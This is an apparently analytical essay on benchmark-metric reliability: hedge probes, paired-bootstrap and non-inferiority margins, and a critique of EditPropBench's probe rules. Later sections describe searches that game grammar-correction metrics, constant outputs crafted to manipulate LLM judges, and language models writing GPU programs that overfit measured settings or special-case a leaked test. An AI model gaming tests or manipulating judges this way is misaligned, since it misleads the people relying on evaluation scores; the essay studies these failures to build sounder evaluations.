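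Qin and colleagues tried a generic rubric on 45 hard tasks. It asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalised hedging. The attacker exploited it on 64% of the tasks (95% interval 49% to 78%). The attacker found no exploits in 45 tasks with rubrics based on the certificates, but this comparison favours those rubrics because the checker used the same certificates. Qin and colleagues chose tasks on which at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed, so the 64% is not a typical rate. The rate also depends on which model checks the answers. In a related test with the rubrics and answers held fixed, it was 33%, 67% or 76% depending on the checker.

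In 36 tests on questions that the evidence did answer, the same generic rubric always ranked the correct answer above a needless refusal and a confident mistake. These tests were easier because they used prepared wrong answers instead of an attacker. Penalising hedges works when a firm answer is available, so a designer who used only such questions in a benchmark could miss the problem.

Rewarding all hedges would be no better, because a needless refusal would then score well on answerable questions. *PReMISE* (2026) uses a narrower criterion, telling its judge to look for "pervasive strategic hedging", meaning vagueness throughout an answer that avoids any verifiable claim. This allows one justified qualification, but the judge still has to decide whether the vagueness is deliberate.

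Judges can also penalise cautious wording that does no harm. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a benchmark of job-interview answers, the language model Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 1 to "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". The model's stated reason was a lack of detail, but the paper suggests that "I try to" may have made a sound answer seem unconfident.

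A hedge is the right change when an edit weakens the evidence for a claim. If a manuscript says that tests on 215 documents "establish" which system is better, and the corpus shrinks to 80, "suggest" may be the correct revision. Kruthof leaves such edits out of EditPropBench because a model might reasonably refuse to weaken an author's claim without saying so. With these edits excluded, Hedge-Bot should score 0, but passing this probe does not show whether the scorer can recognise a justified hedge.

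If 10% of the required updates called for weaker claims, a program that hedged every sentence could legitimately score an ERA of up to 0.10. It would also add doubt to protected statements such as "we trained for ten epochs", which CDR should count as damage.

### What a hedge probe must hold fixed

The correct score for a padded text is known only if the padding leaves the text's quality unchanged. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) handles this fairly well in a test of judges that compare two answers. A language model lengthens only the worse answer, by about 50%, with instructions to keep its content and add no new facts, arguments or conclusions, so that answer should still be the worse one.

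*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) uses a looser prompt. It calls for phrases such as "research suggests" and forbids genuine improvement, but allows one or two correct, trivial facts and requires only that more than 80% of the problematic content remain. An answer with an extra true fact and fewer faults might deserve a slightly higher score, so a small rise would be hard to interpret.

The safest way to build this baseline for an editing benchmark is to keep the original sentence word for word and append a fixed clause. The clause must not assert the new value or add any relevant fact, and the baseline should skip sentences for which a weaker claim would be correct. One variant of the clause should mention the new value without asserting it, to test the matcher, and another should leave the new value out, to test the judge.

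The designer also needs to separate the effect of caution from the effect of length. Ramprasad and Wallace's extra phrases suggest a way to do this, since they tried a neutral filler sentence as well as the hedge. Scoring the same sentence with and without the correct update gives six outputs with known scores:

| Sentence | No added clause | Neutral clause | Hedge clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still says 215 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
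| Correctly changed to 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the uncorrected sentence gains credit with either clause, the scorer is rewarding length; if it gains credit only with the hedge, the scorer is rewarding caution. If the corrected sentence loses credit only with the hedge, that suggests the judge penalises cautious wording. The hedge must not undermine the correction. "Though other collections may be larger or smaller" would work, but "though the true number may be quite different" would cast doubt on the 80, and the corrected sentence would no longer clearly deserve full credit.

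## Deciding pass, fail or indeterminate with a paired bootstrap

A probe that deserves no credit may not score exactly 0, because LLM judges make occasional mistakes. Even a fairly sound metric may credit a hedged manuscript for a sentence or two. The designer must therefore set a margin, the largest undeserved advantage they will tolerate, and then check whether there are enough test items to rule out a larger one. A paired bootstrap checks this by resampling the items.

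### From item scores to a verdict

*Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) described the method for comparing translation systems. BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average does not apply. Koehn drew 300 sentences at random from a test set of 300, with replacement, so some sentences appeared several times and others not at all. Repeating this 1,000 times and scoring each draw shows roughly how much the score would vary across new test sets of the same size. Koehn checked the resulting 95% intervals on 100 test sets, treating the score on all 30,000 available sentences as the true score. Of the 100 intervals, 97 contained the true score.

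The paired version scores two systems on the same sentences in each draw. Koehn compared translation from Spanish with translation from Danish. Their scores differed by 2.0 BLEU points on the full set. The method found Spanish better with 95% confidence on 65 of the 100 small sets.

Koehn wanted to know whether one system was better than another. To test a metric, a designer asks whether a probe's advantage over a comparator, such as the unchanged text, could be larger than the margin:

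1. Score the probe and the comparator on every item, and subtract.
2. Draw as many items as the benchmark has, with replacement, keeping each item's two scores together.
3. Average the differences in the draw.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the averages. The upper limit is the value that 95% of them do not exceed, and the lower limit is the value that 5% do not exceed.
5. The probe passes if the upper limit is at most the margin and fails if the lower limit is above the margin. Otherwise the verdict is indeterminate.

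For example, suppose a hedge probe and the unchanged text are scored on ten items, each with four hard units, and the margin is 0.05:

| Item | Hedge probe | Unchanged text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Item 7 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| The other eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On item 3, the judge wrongly credits the same sentence in both texts. Subtracting one score from the other removes this error, which the hedge did not cause. The mean difference is 0.025, half the margin.

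Only item 7 contributes to the average, so each draw's average is 0.025 times the number of times item 7 appears. It appears at most twice in 93% of draws and at most three times in 99%, so the upper limit is 3 × 0.025 = 0.075, and the lower limit is 0. The verdict is indeterminate, although the observed advantage was well within the margin. If the designer resampled the two sets of scores separately, the error on item 3 would no longer cancel and the upper limit would rise to 0.10.

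Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the benefit of pairing. If SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two mean scores and r is the correlation between the scores across items, then

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B)

With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example says that it falls by a third, but the formula gives a half.)

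Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary when a score is a plain average over many questions, because the standard error gives the interval. EditPropBench's ERA differs slightly from such an average because Kruthof pools the hard units of all items, 461 in total, and each item can have from one to seven. One wrong credit changes an item's own score by 1 if the item has one hard unit and by 0.14 if it has seven, but it always changes the pooled score by 1/461. The bootstrap can account for this pooling by recalculating the pooled score on every draw.

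### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

An ordinary significance test asks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. In the ten-item example they do not, and a designer might report that the probe showed no significant advantage and call this a pass. Suppose the benchmark instead has 100 items and the hedge gains 0.25 on ten of them:

| Items | Mean advantage | Lower limit | Upper limit | Significance test | Test against a margin of 0.05 |
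|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.075 | No difference found | Indeterminate |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | Probe significantly better | Pass |

A small benchmark passes the significance test more easily because an exploit is harder to detect with few items, so a designer could get a pass by testing fewer. The margin test is harder to pass with a small benchmark, which cannot rule out a large advantage.

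Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or safer treatment is about as good as the standard one. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a boundary fixed in advance.

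The suitable test is a non-inferiority test. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* states the claim to be shown as C − T < M, where C is the effectiveness of the standard treatment, T is that of the new one, and M is the margin. The test assumes that C − T is at least M until the data show otherwise. For a metric, the test assumes at the start that the exploit exists and is worth at least the margin. The one-sided 95% limit in the procedure above is the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval, which such trials commonly use.

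The telemedicine review also gives two reasons why a study may miss a real difference. The sample may be too small, or the study may be unable to detect the difference at all. Adding items fixes only the first problem, so the designer also needs a positive control to check that the metric can detect differences.

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about which differences matter. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* recommends justifying the margin in advance and setting it below the smallest plausible benefit of the standard treatment over a placebo, so that a useless treatment cannot qualify as noninferior. For a benchmark, the equivalent is to set the margin below the smallest difference between systems that readers are supposed to take seriously.

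EditPropBench's hedging rules use a margin of +0.05, and Kruthof also treats 0.05 as the smallest important difference in ERA. If the margin applies to ERA, a trick that raised the score by 0.049 would pass, even though this is more than twice Claude Haiku 4.5's lead of 0.022 over the find-and-replace program on the stress-test corpus. The lower end of that lead's confidence interval is 0.012, so by the medical rule the margin for that comparison should be below 0.012.

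### What 122 items can show

For a plain average over independent items, the upper limit is approximately

mean + 1.645 × SD / √n

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of items. With an SD of 0.20 and EditPropBench's 122 items, the limit lies 1.645 × 0.20 / 11.05 = 0.030 above the mean. Here is how that changes with the number of items, again for a margin of 0.05:

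| Independent items | Upper limit minus mean | Largest mean that passes | Chance that a probe with no real advantage passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.060 | −0.010 | 39% |
| 60 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 61% |
| 122 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 87% |
| 500 | 0.015 | 0.035 | Over 99% |

With 30 items, a probe has to score below its comparator to pass. An indeterminate verdict on a small pilot is therefore no reason to suspect the metric. A designer can work out beforehand whether a pilot of a given size is worth running. With a margin of 0.012, a sound metric would need about 1,700 items to have an 80% chance of passing.

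The upper limit depends on the SD as much as on the number of items, and an SD of 0.20 is probably high for a probe that scores 0 on nearly every item. If a hedge gains 0.25 on 5% of items and nothing on the rest, the SD is about 0.054, and with 122 items the upper limit is 0.008 above the mean. Kruthof does not report the SD for any probe.

### Items that share a manuscript

EditPropBench's 122 items come from 89 manuscripts, because some appear with two different edits. A judge that misreads a sentence in one of these manuscripts may do so under both edits, so the two items provide less information than two unrelated ones.

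The usual correction is the design effect from survey research. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well it predicts the spread of language models' benchmark scores. When each source supplies V items, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. If no EditPropBench manuscript has more than two edits, 33 of them have two and 56 have one. With unequal groups, V becomes the average group size as seen from an item, which is (56 × 1 + 33 × 4)/122 = 1.54. Even if the paired items always agreed perfectly, the factor would be √1.54 = 1.24, and the upper limit would be 0.037 above the mean instead of 0.030.

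The bootstrap can account for this by drawing 89 manuscripts instead of 122 items, so that a manuscript drawn twice contributes all its items twice. Kruthof resamples manuscripts when comparing language models on the hard stratum but items on the stress-test corpus, and does not say which unit the probe verdicts use. Because so few manuscripts have more than one item, the choice would change a verdict only in a close case.

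It can matter far more on other benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that a model's standard error was 1.34 points when allowing for shared passages and 0.44 when ignoring them. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, whose school mathematics problems are generated from templates by a program. For 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.24 when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent, contained the true score in only 51% of the ten-template draws.

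EditPropBench may have a similar problem at the phrase level, because its implicit sentences use a small fixed set of phrases. If adding a hedge to "of intermediate scope" causes the judge to err in one manuscript, it will probably do so in every manuscript that contains the phrase. The phrases would then be the independent units for a hedge probe, and resampling manuscripts would overstate the certainty of the result.

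*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) shows that the choice of resampling unit can change a conclusion. It compares a data-analysis agent with a larger language model on 80 tasks from ten families of templates. The agent led by 0.237, and resampling tasks gave an interval that excluded zero. Resampling families left the lead unchanged but widened the interval to [−0.125, +0.562], which includes zero.

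The paper warns that ten families are too few for a reliable bootstrap, and Qiu's results support this. With ten templates, resampling whole templates raised coverage from 51% to only 85%. On a coding benchmark with all 40 tasks from one software repository, resampling repositories gave intervals that never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to draw. Qiu achieved coverage of 93% to 98% for scores based on single attempts by instead estimating ρ from separate data and widening the ordinary interval by the design effect. A designer could estimate ρ for hedged phrases this way, using probe outputs from an earlier version of the benchmark.

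### When every difference is zero

The bootstrap fails when a probe gains nothing on any item, which is the best result a probe can have. If all 122 differences are 0, every draw averages 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, just as it would with five items.

A simple calculation gives a more sensible limit. If an exploit works on a share p of all possible items, the chance of finding it on none of n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest share that the data have not ruled out:

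p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this rule, excluding a rate of 5% takes at least 60 items with no exploits (59 by the exact formula). With 122 items the upper limit is 2.4%, and with 89, counting each manuscript once, it is 3.3%. An item can gain at most 1, so a probe that gains nothing on any of 122 items has a mean advantage of at most 0.024 at this confidence level. It still passes a margin of 0.05, but because there are enough items, not because the interval has no width.

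The bootstrap remains too optimistic when the exploit works on a few items. The comparison below is for 122 independent items, with a gain of a full point on each exploited item:

| Exploited items | Mean advantage | Bootstrap upper limit | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.062 |

With three exploited items, the probe passes at a margin of 0.05 using the bootstrap limit but not using the exact binomial limit. The bootstrap resamples the observed data as if the true rate were 3 in 122, but three exploits could easily occur if the true rate were twice that.

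Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in simulations where the true value was known. On small benchmarks, both the bootstrap and the standard-error formula gave intervals that were too narrow. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the formula contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals for simple right-or-wrong scores, or Bayesian intervals that start with every success rate equally likely. With no exploits in 122 items, the Bayesian version also gives an upper limit of 2.4%. Miller's advice to use the standard error assumes a large number of questions. For a probe, the number of nonzero differences matters more, and it may be two or three even in a benchmark of several hundred items.

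The lower limit can mislead too. In the ten-item example it was 0, but it could not have been lower, because no difference was negative. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of how well AI systems check code and data, treats such a bound as an artefact and replaces the interval. It also reports that intervals from two methods for paired comparisons contained the true value only 41.6% and 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Such errors would not be visible on real data, where the true value is unknown, so a designer should test an interval method on simulated scores with a known advantage before relying on it.

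Partial gains make the exact calculation harder, because an item may gain 0.25 instead of 1. A cautious designer can count every item that gains anything as fully exploited. If the probe passes on that count, it would also pass on a more precise one.

### Several bounds at once

Whether a set of probes needs a correction for multiple testing depends on what the designer wants to claim. No correction is needed if a metric is accepted only when it passes every probe. A metric with a serious exploit could then be accepted only if it passed the probe for that exploit by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other probes there are.

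If the designer makes a separate claim for each probe, such as "hedging is not rewarded" and "truncation is not rewarded", the chance of at least one false pass grows with the number of claims. With four independent bounds that each have a 5% chance of a false pass, it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which compares ways of prompting a language model, uses the Bonferroni correction for this problem. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of verdicts, and describes the resulting control as only approximate because the bootstrap intervals are approximate. With four bounds, each needs a one-sided 98.75% limit. For an SD of 0.20 and 122 items, that limit is 0.041 above the mean, compared with 0.030 for a 95% limit.

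Requiring a metric to pass every probe also makes it harder for a sound metric to pass. In the same setting, a sound metric passes one bound 87% of the time but all four only 57% of the time, if the results are independent. Using more items or fewer probes would raise that rate. Counting indeterminate verdicts as passes would raise it too, but would remove the 5% guarantee, because an exploit could then pass whenever the data were too weak to detect it.

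### EditPropBench's eight rules

Kruthof lists eight rules, with verdicts on three corpora. The largest is the main corpus of 122 items, which Kruthof calls the cascade scale. The paper does not give the sizes of the pilot and scaled corpora.

| Probe and quantity | Bound | Pilot | Scaled | Main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, maximum CDR | 0.10 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Identity, maximum CCG | 0.05 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
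| Half-Identity, maximum CCG | 0.05 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hedge-Bot v2, paired upper limit | +0.05 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hedge-Bot v3, paired upper limit | +0.05 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Truncation-Abuse, paired upper limit | +0.05 | Pass | Pass | Indeterminate |
| Three-Quarter-Identity, paired upper limit | Not stated | Pass | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Null, maximum LES | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

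Of the 24 verdicts, 21 are passes and three are indeterminate. Only four of the eight rules are paired, although Kruthof writes that each probe has a paired-bootstrap bound. The other four set a fixed ceiling on a score.

#### What Kruthof means by indeterminate

In the procedure above, a verdict is indeterminate when the data are too few or too variable. Kruthof uses the word when LES is too low for CCG to be informative. CCG multiplies the gap between local success and global consistency by a factor that depends on LES, and the largest possible CCG occurs when consistency is 0:

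| LES | Multiplier | Largest possible CCG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.119 | 0.072 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 0.8 | 0.881 | 0.705 |

A probe with an LES of 0.5 cannot have a CCG above 0.009, so it cannot exceed any comparator's CCG by more than that. It would stay below a bound of +0.05 however badly the metric worked. Calling this a pass would be wrong, so Kruthof is right to have a separate verdict for it. Adding items would not change this, because the multiplier stays the same.

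But the same reasoning applies to several of the passes. The identity probe's LES, and probably Half-Identity's, is too low for CCG to reach the bound of 0.05. Hedge-Bot makes no real changes, so its LES should be 0. If its paired bounds refer to CCG, its six passes are as uninformative as the three verdicts that Kruthof marks indeterminate. They are informative only if the hedge rules use another metric, such as ERA, but the paper does not say that they do.

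The direction of the bounds also matters. An upper bound on CCG can catch a score that includes an inconsistency the trivial output did not create, but it cannot catch undeserved credit, which would make CCG too low because a high CCG is a bad result. The identity probe's upper bound on CDR has the same limitation, since a high CDR is also bad. Of the rules that name a metric, only the null probe's LES bound limits how much credit a probe can earn.

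*VeeReview* (2026), a study of code changes written by AI agents, reports a similar fault in its own decision rule. The rule required only that a confidence interval exclude zero, so an effect opposite to the predicted one could also meet it. One result did go in the opposite direction.

None of the eight rules mentions ERA, the headline metric, which measures credit for carrying an edit through the text (cascade credit). Yet Kruthof concludes that the probes "do not obtain spurious cascade credit". The most direct evidence for this is Edit-Direct-Target-Only's ERA of 0.041. Kruthof lists that probe among those that cleared the rules, but the rules have no row for it.

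#### The missing comparator

A paired bound depends on what the probe is paired with, and Kruthof does not name the comparator for any of the four. Suppose that hedging earned an undeserved ERA of 0.30 on the stress-test corpus, where the find-and-replace program scores 0.75:

| Comparator | Comparator's ERA | Difference | Verdict with a margin of +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged manuscript | 0 | +0.30 | Fail |
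| Find-and-replace program | 0.75 | −0.45 | Pass |

With the stronger comparator, the scorer could give false credit for three quarters of the required updates before the rule flagged a problem. The unchanged manuscript is the natural comparator for a hedge probe, because the two texts differ only in the hedges. For a partial edit, the designer can subtract the share of updates the probe actually made, and any remaining credit is false. Kruthof's released code for the probes and scorer should show which comparator the bounds use, but the paper needs to state it for readers to interpret its verdicts.

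#### The relaxed CDR bound

Kruthof raised the bound on the identity probe's CDR from 0.05 to 0.10 before the public release, after the judge's false alarm on one unchanged manuscript. Kruthof says the other bounds stayed the same.

The published figures for this episode do not fit together. If the bound applies to the mean CDR over all items, which was 0.007, the probe was already far below 0.05 and the bound did not need to change. If it applies to the worst item, a mean of 0.007 implies a total of about 0.85, and a single item with a CDR of 0.85 would also fail the new bound. Smaller errors on other items could have made up the total, but it would take at least 15 such items if each stayed within the old bound of 0.05. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy. With a mean of 0.0007, the one affected item would have a CDR of about 0.085, which is above the old bound and below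 the new one.

The change is defensible, since an LLM judge will sometimes make mistakes, and Kruthof disclosed it. But Kruthof chose the new bound to admit a score already observed, so that score can't count as a successful test. Kruthof could have anticipated the error, because the judge was right on 57 of 60 held-out cases about protected sentences. Those cases were deliberately difficult, but they show that false verdicts occur.

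A bound on the worst item also becomes harder to meet as a corpus grows. If each item has a 1% chance of a false alarm large enough to break the bound, a corpus of 122 items has a 71% chance of at least one. A bound on the mean, with a confidence limit, avoids this problem and can allow for the judge's known error rate from the start.

#### How much the preregistration settles

Kruthof describes the bounds as preregistered, meaning fixed before the results were known, but does not say where or when they were registered. *BRIDGE* (2026), which tests a gate for accepting updates to medical models, discloses that its registration is internal and that the author recorded the times. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* discloses that its main set of comparisons changed twice after pilot results had come in, before the plan was final. Readers need such details to judge how much freedom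 the researchers had.

Kruthof's summary is also more favourable than the verdicts. Kruthof writes there that the partial-edit probes cleared the gate, but Three-Quarter-Identity passed only on the pilot and was indeterminate on the scaled and main corpora. The margin for the pilot pass is missing too, so readers cannot check it. The summary does mention the indeterminate verdict for Truncation-Abuse.

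A rule for ERA would avoid most of these difficulties. For Hedge-Bot, it could require that the probe's ERA on the hard stratum exceed the unchanged manuscript's by at most 0.05. This could be checked against the one-sided 95% upper limit on the difference, calculated by resampling the 89 manuscripts, or against the exact limit if the hedges gain credit on only a few items. ERA doesn't depend on LES, so a low LES could not make this verdict indeterminate. The calculation needs only the judge's verdicts on the two sets of outputs, with no new edits from a language model.

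## Outputs optimised against a metric

EditPropBench's probes all follow fixed rules, so Kruthof's verdicts do not show how reliable the scorer would be if someone used it to score many candidate outputs and kept the highest-scoring one.

A metric can pass every fixed probe and still fail when someone searches for high-scoring outputs, because one scoring mistake is enough. Suppose a metric wrongly gives the top score to one sentence in 100,000. A designer who tries five simple outputs will almost certainly miss them, but a search through 1.16 million sentences should find about 12.

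The Scribendi Score gives an unchanged text exactly 0. In *Is this the end of the gold standard?*, Islam and Magnani (2021) scored "He He He He He He" as a correction of "He is going school". SOME, an earlier metric with a scale of roughly 0 to 1, gave it 0.87, while Scribendi correctly gave it −1, its lowest score. Although Scribendi passed both tests, a search later got close to its maximum score by swapping one word in each sentence.

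### Sham corrections found by search

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, ran such searches against metrics that need no reference correction. They used the development set of BEA-2019, a grammar-correction dataset with 4,384 sentences. For comparison they took ten real systems, three of which combine the outputs of the other seven. They built four sham systems, which try to score well without correcting anything. Three of them target metrics that are not LLM judges:

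| Metric | How the sham system chooses its output | Sham score | Best real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOME | Returns the best-scoring of 1,157,370 sentences for every input | 1.013 | 0.846 |
| Scribendi | Swaps one word of the input | 4,179 | 2,200 |
| IMPARA | Returns the best-scoring of the 256 stored sentences most similar to the input | 0.911 | 0.763 |

The sentence that won on SOME was "The weather is mild." SOME adds up scores for grammar (G), fluency (F) and preservation of meaning (M):

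SOME = 0.55 G + 0.43 F + 0.02 M

As a correction of "You will be interesting in this job?", the weather sentence has a G of 1.031, an F of 1.012 and an M of 0.431. Scores can exceed 1 because the program rescales its models' ratings without capping them. The three terms contribute 0.567, 0.435 and 0.009, for a total of 1.011. The total would still be 1.002 with an M of 0, so SOME hardly penalises an output that is unrelated to the input.

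The weight on meaning would have to be about 0.24, twelve times its actual value, for the weather sentence to lose its lead. This assumes that the best real system preserves meaning perfectly and that the weights on grammar and fluency stay in their present proportion to each other.

Yoshimura, Kaneko and colleagues (2020) set the meaning score's low weight in *SOME* by trying weights in steps of 0.01 and keeping the combination that best reproduced human rankings of real systems' outputs. On its own, the meaning score picked the better of two outputs 50.4% of the time, which is close to chance. They suggest this is because a correction, good or bad, shares most of its words with the original and so seldom changes the meaning. The weight was reasonable for those systems, but it means the metric barely penalises a system that ignores its input.

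Scribendi and IMPARA have filters against unrelated outputs. Scribendi gives a sentence +1 if its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model, is lower than the original's and if its spelling or its set of words is at least 80% similar. The search changed "You will be interesting in this job?" to "What will be interesting in this job?", which leaves the error in place and changes the question. Perplexity fell only from 225.19 to 221.81, but the edit got the full point because any fall is enough and the similarity was 0.894.

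A one-word swap nearly always passes this filter. Scribendi's spelling measure counts a replaced letter as two edits and divides the number of edits by the combined length of the two sentences. Replacing one four-letter word with another therefore adds at most 8 edits, few enough for any sentence longer than 20 characters to pass. When the search found no suitable swap, it returned the input unchanged, which scores 0, so the total score of 4,179 means that it succeeded on 95% of the sentences.

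IMPARA's filter compares meanings instead of spellings. It converts both sentences to vectors and gives a score of 0 unless their similarity exceeds 0.9. For the same question, the search returned "I hope it will be a suitable job for me", which also mentions a job and just passes with a similarity of 0.902. Above the threshold, the score depends only on how well written the output is, so an unrelated but well-written sentence can score higher than a careful correction.

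The fourth sham system outputs text meant to manipulate an LLM judge instead of correcting the sentence. It ranked first in five of the six combinations of judge and grading method in the main comparison. In wider tests, some larger models resisted it, but not consistently.

### Why high correlation gave no protection

Goto and colleagues note that these metrics' correlations with human rankings exceeded 0.9 in most cases on SEEDA, a benchmark in which people ranked 14 sets of corrections. The more recent *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of only 0.60 to 0.84 for Scribendi across SEEDA's settings, compared with 0.87 to 0.97 for SOME and 0.89 to 0.98 for IMPARA.

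A correlation describes only the systems that went into it. Let Q be the combined score for grammar and fluency and γ the weight on meaning. If every honest system preserves meaning about equally well, M is a constant c, and

score = (1 − γ) Q + γc

This is a linear function of Q, so its correlation with the human ranking is the same whether γ is 0.02 or 0.5. We therefore cannot tell from the honest systems whether the metric gives meaning enough weight. The weight matters only when the comparison includes a system with a very different M.

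One such system can change the correlation a lot. If a metric ranks 14 genuine systems exactly as people do, its rank correlation is 1. Adding a sham system that the metric ranks first and people rank last lowers the correlation to 0.625.

Goto and colleagues repeated their searches on SEEDA, the source of the high correlations. "The weather is mild." again scored 1.013 on SOME, while the best of the 14 sets, fluent corrections written by people, scored 0.846. The sham outputs for Scribendi and IMPARA also beat all 14 sets.

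Ryu and colleagues' own metric, SURE, reaches correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 on SEEDA. They trained it on pairs of human and machine corrections, with extra labels for whether each error had been fixed. Those labels address a weakness of the older metrics, but both texts in each pair are attempts to correct the sentence. Only a search for outputs that SURE scores highly would show how it scores text that isn't an attempt at correction.

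Experiments outside language also suggest being cautious about relying on a high correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trained AI systems on an imperfect reward while assuming different correlations between that reward and the true one. In two simulated environments, assuming a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 gave more robust results than assuming 0.9.

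### Averaging ranks over several metrics

Most of the sham outputs did well only on the metric they targeted, so Goto and colleagues tried combining metrics by ranking the 14 systems on each one and averaging the ranks. They used two settings. The absolute setting ranks systems by their total or average scores on SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA. The relative setting compares systems sentence by sentence, as human raters do, and adds six LLM-judge metrics to those three.

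| Sham system's target | Place in absolute setting | Place in relative setting |
|---|---|---|
| SOME | 10th (tied) | 14th |
| Scribendi | 9th | 13th |
| IMPARA | 5th | 12th |
| LLM judges | 14th | 6th |

No sham system wins any longer, and most fall far down the ranking, but the one built for IMPARA still beats six real systems in the absolute setting. It ranked first on IMPARA, second on SOME and 12th on Scribendi, for an average rank of 5. It scored 0.857 on SOME, higher than any real system, although the search had not targeted SOME. A system that returns "The weather is mild." for every input still ranks above two real grammar correctors.

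Averaging helps only if the metrics make different mistakes. Six of the nine metrics in the relative setting are LLM judges, so a single manipulation can raise a system's rank on most of them at once. This explains why the sham system aimed at judges finishes sixth in the relative setting but last in the absolute setting, which has no judges.

Ranking each system by its worst place would work better on the three absolute metrics. The IMPARA sham's worst place is 12th, and the other three shams' are 13th or 14th. Only one real system places as low as 12th on any of the metrics, and none places lower. However, this rule could be unfair to a good system that one metric scores too low. Goto and colleagues' searches also targeted individual metrics, so the results do not show how either rule would perform if someone searched against the combined ranking.

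Another possible repair is to change how a metric combines its components. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) takes the geometric mean of two scores on some tasks, so that a submission cannot win on one alone. If SOME combined its quality and meaning scores this way, the weather sentence would get about 0.66 on the job question, and the best real system would get about 0.92 if it preserves meaning perfectly.

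*What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language models by reward, argues that adjusting weights only moves an exploit elsewhere. In its example, the total reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. It recommends rewarding other qualities only when the answer is correct. Scribendi and IMPARA already have such a condition, but it requires similarity instead of correctness, and the searches met it without correcting anything.

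### Constant answers on benchmarks with LLM judges

AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a system 805 instructions and has a language model compare each answer with one from a reference model. In the best-known use of a constant output, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same text for every instruction, as reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. Its length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time.

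The same experiment shows that a fixed probe may reveal little. Constant answers written only to praise their own quality or sound persuasive won less than 1% of comparisons. A designer who had tested only those would have concluded that the judge was safe. But a constant answer written by hand to manipulate the judge won 76.8%, and a random search raised this to 86.5%. The search used instructions from another dataset, so keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented it.

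The judge was a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so the 86.5% is weak evidence about the judges in use now. The weakness did persist in some newer models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o marked answers consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. Two large open models accepted a stock opening phrase with no answer after it in 60% to 90% of cases. The paper also presents judges trained to reject such replies, which accepted them much less often.

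Testing has also become stricter. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) gives judges two identical answers, for which the only right verdict is a tie. One judge preferred one of the copies in 2 of 102 cases. This 2% rate was below the 5% limit, but its one-sided upper bound was 6%, so the judge did not pass. The test is still a fixed probe, however, and would not reveal what a search could find.

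### Gaming that nobody intended

Selection can produce the same result when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models write fast programs for graphics processors. In each round, a model revised the current program, and the revision replaced the current version only if it scored higher on a few test settings. Gallego then ran the final program on a setting not used in the search.

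Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the measured settings, 16 (30%) did not keep that gain on a new setting. Nine of the 16 had been tuned to the measured settings. One of them ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on those settings and 0.90 times as fast on the new one. Two others gave wrong results on the new setting, and three used strategies that suited only the measured data. The last two were real improvements, but the gain did not appear because the hardware was already at its limit.

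The 30% also excludes some gaming, because some task descriptions revealed the new setting by mistake and four programs passed by including a special case for it. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the searches, those special cases disappeared. Most combinations of model and task had only one run, all on one type of chip, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere.

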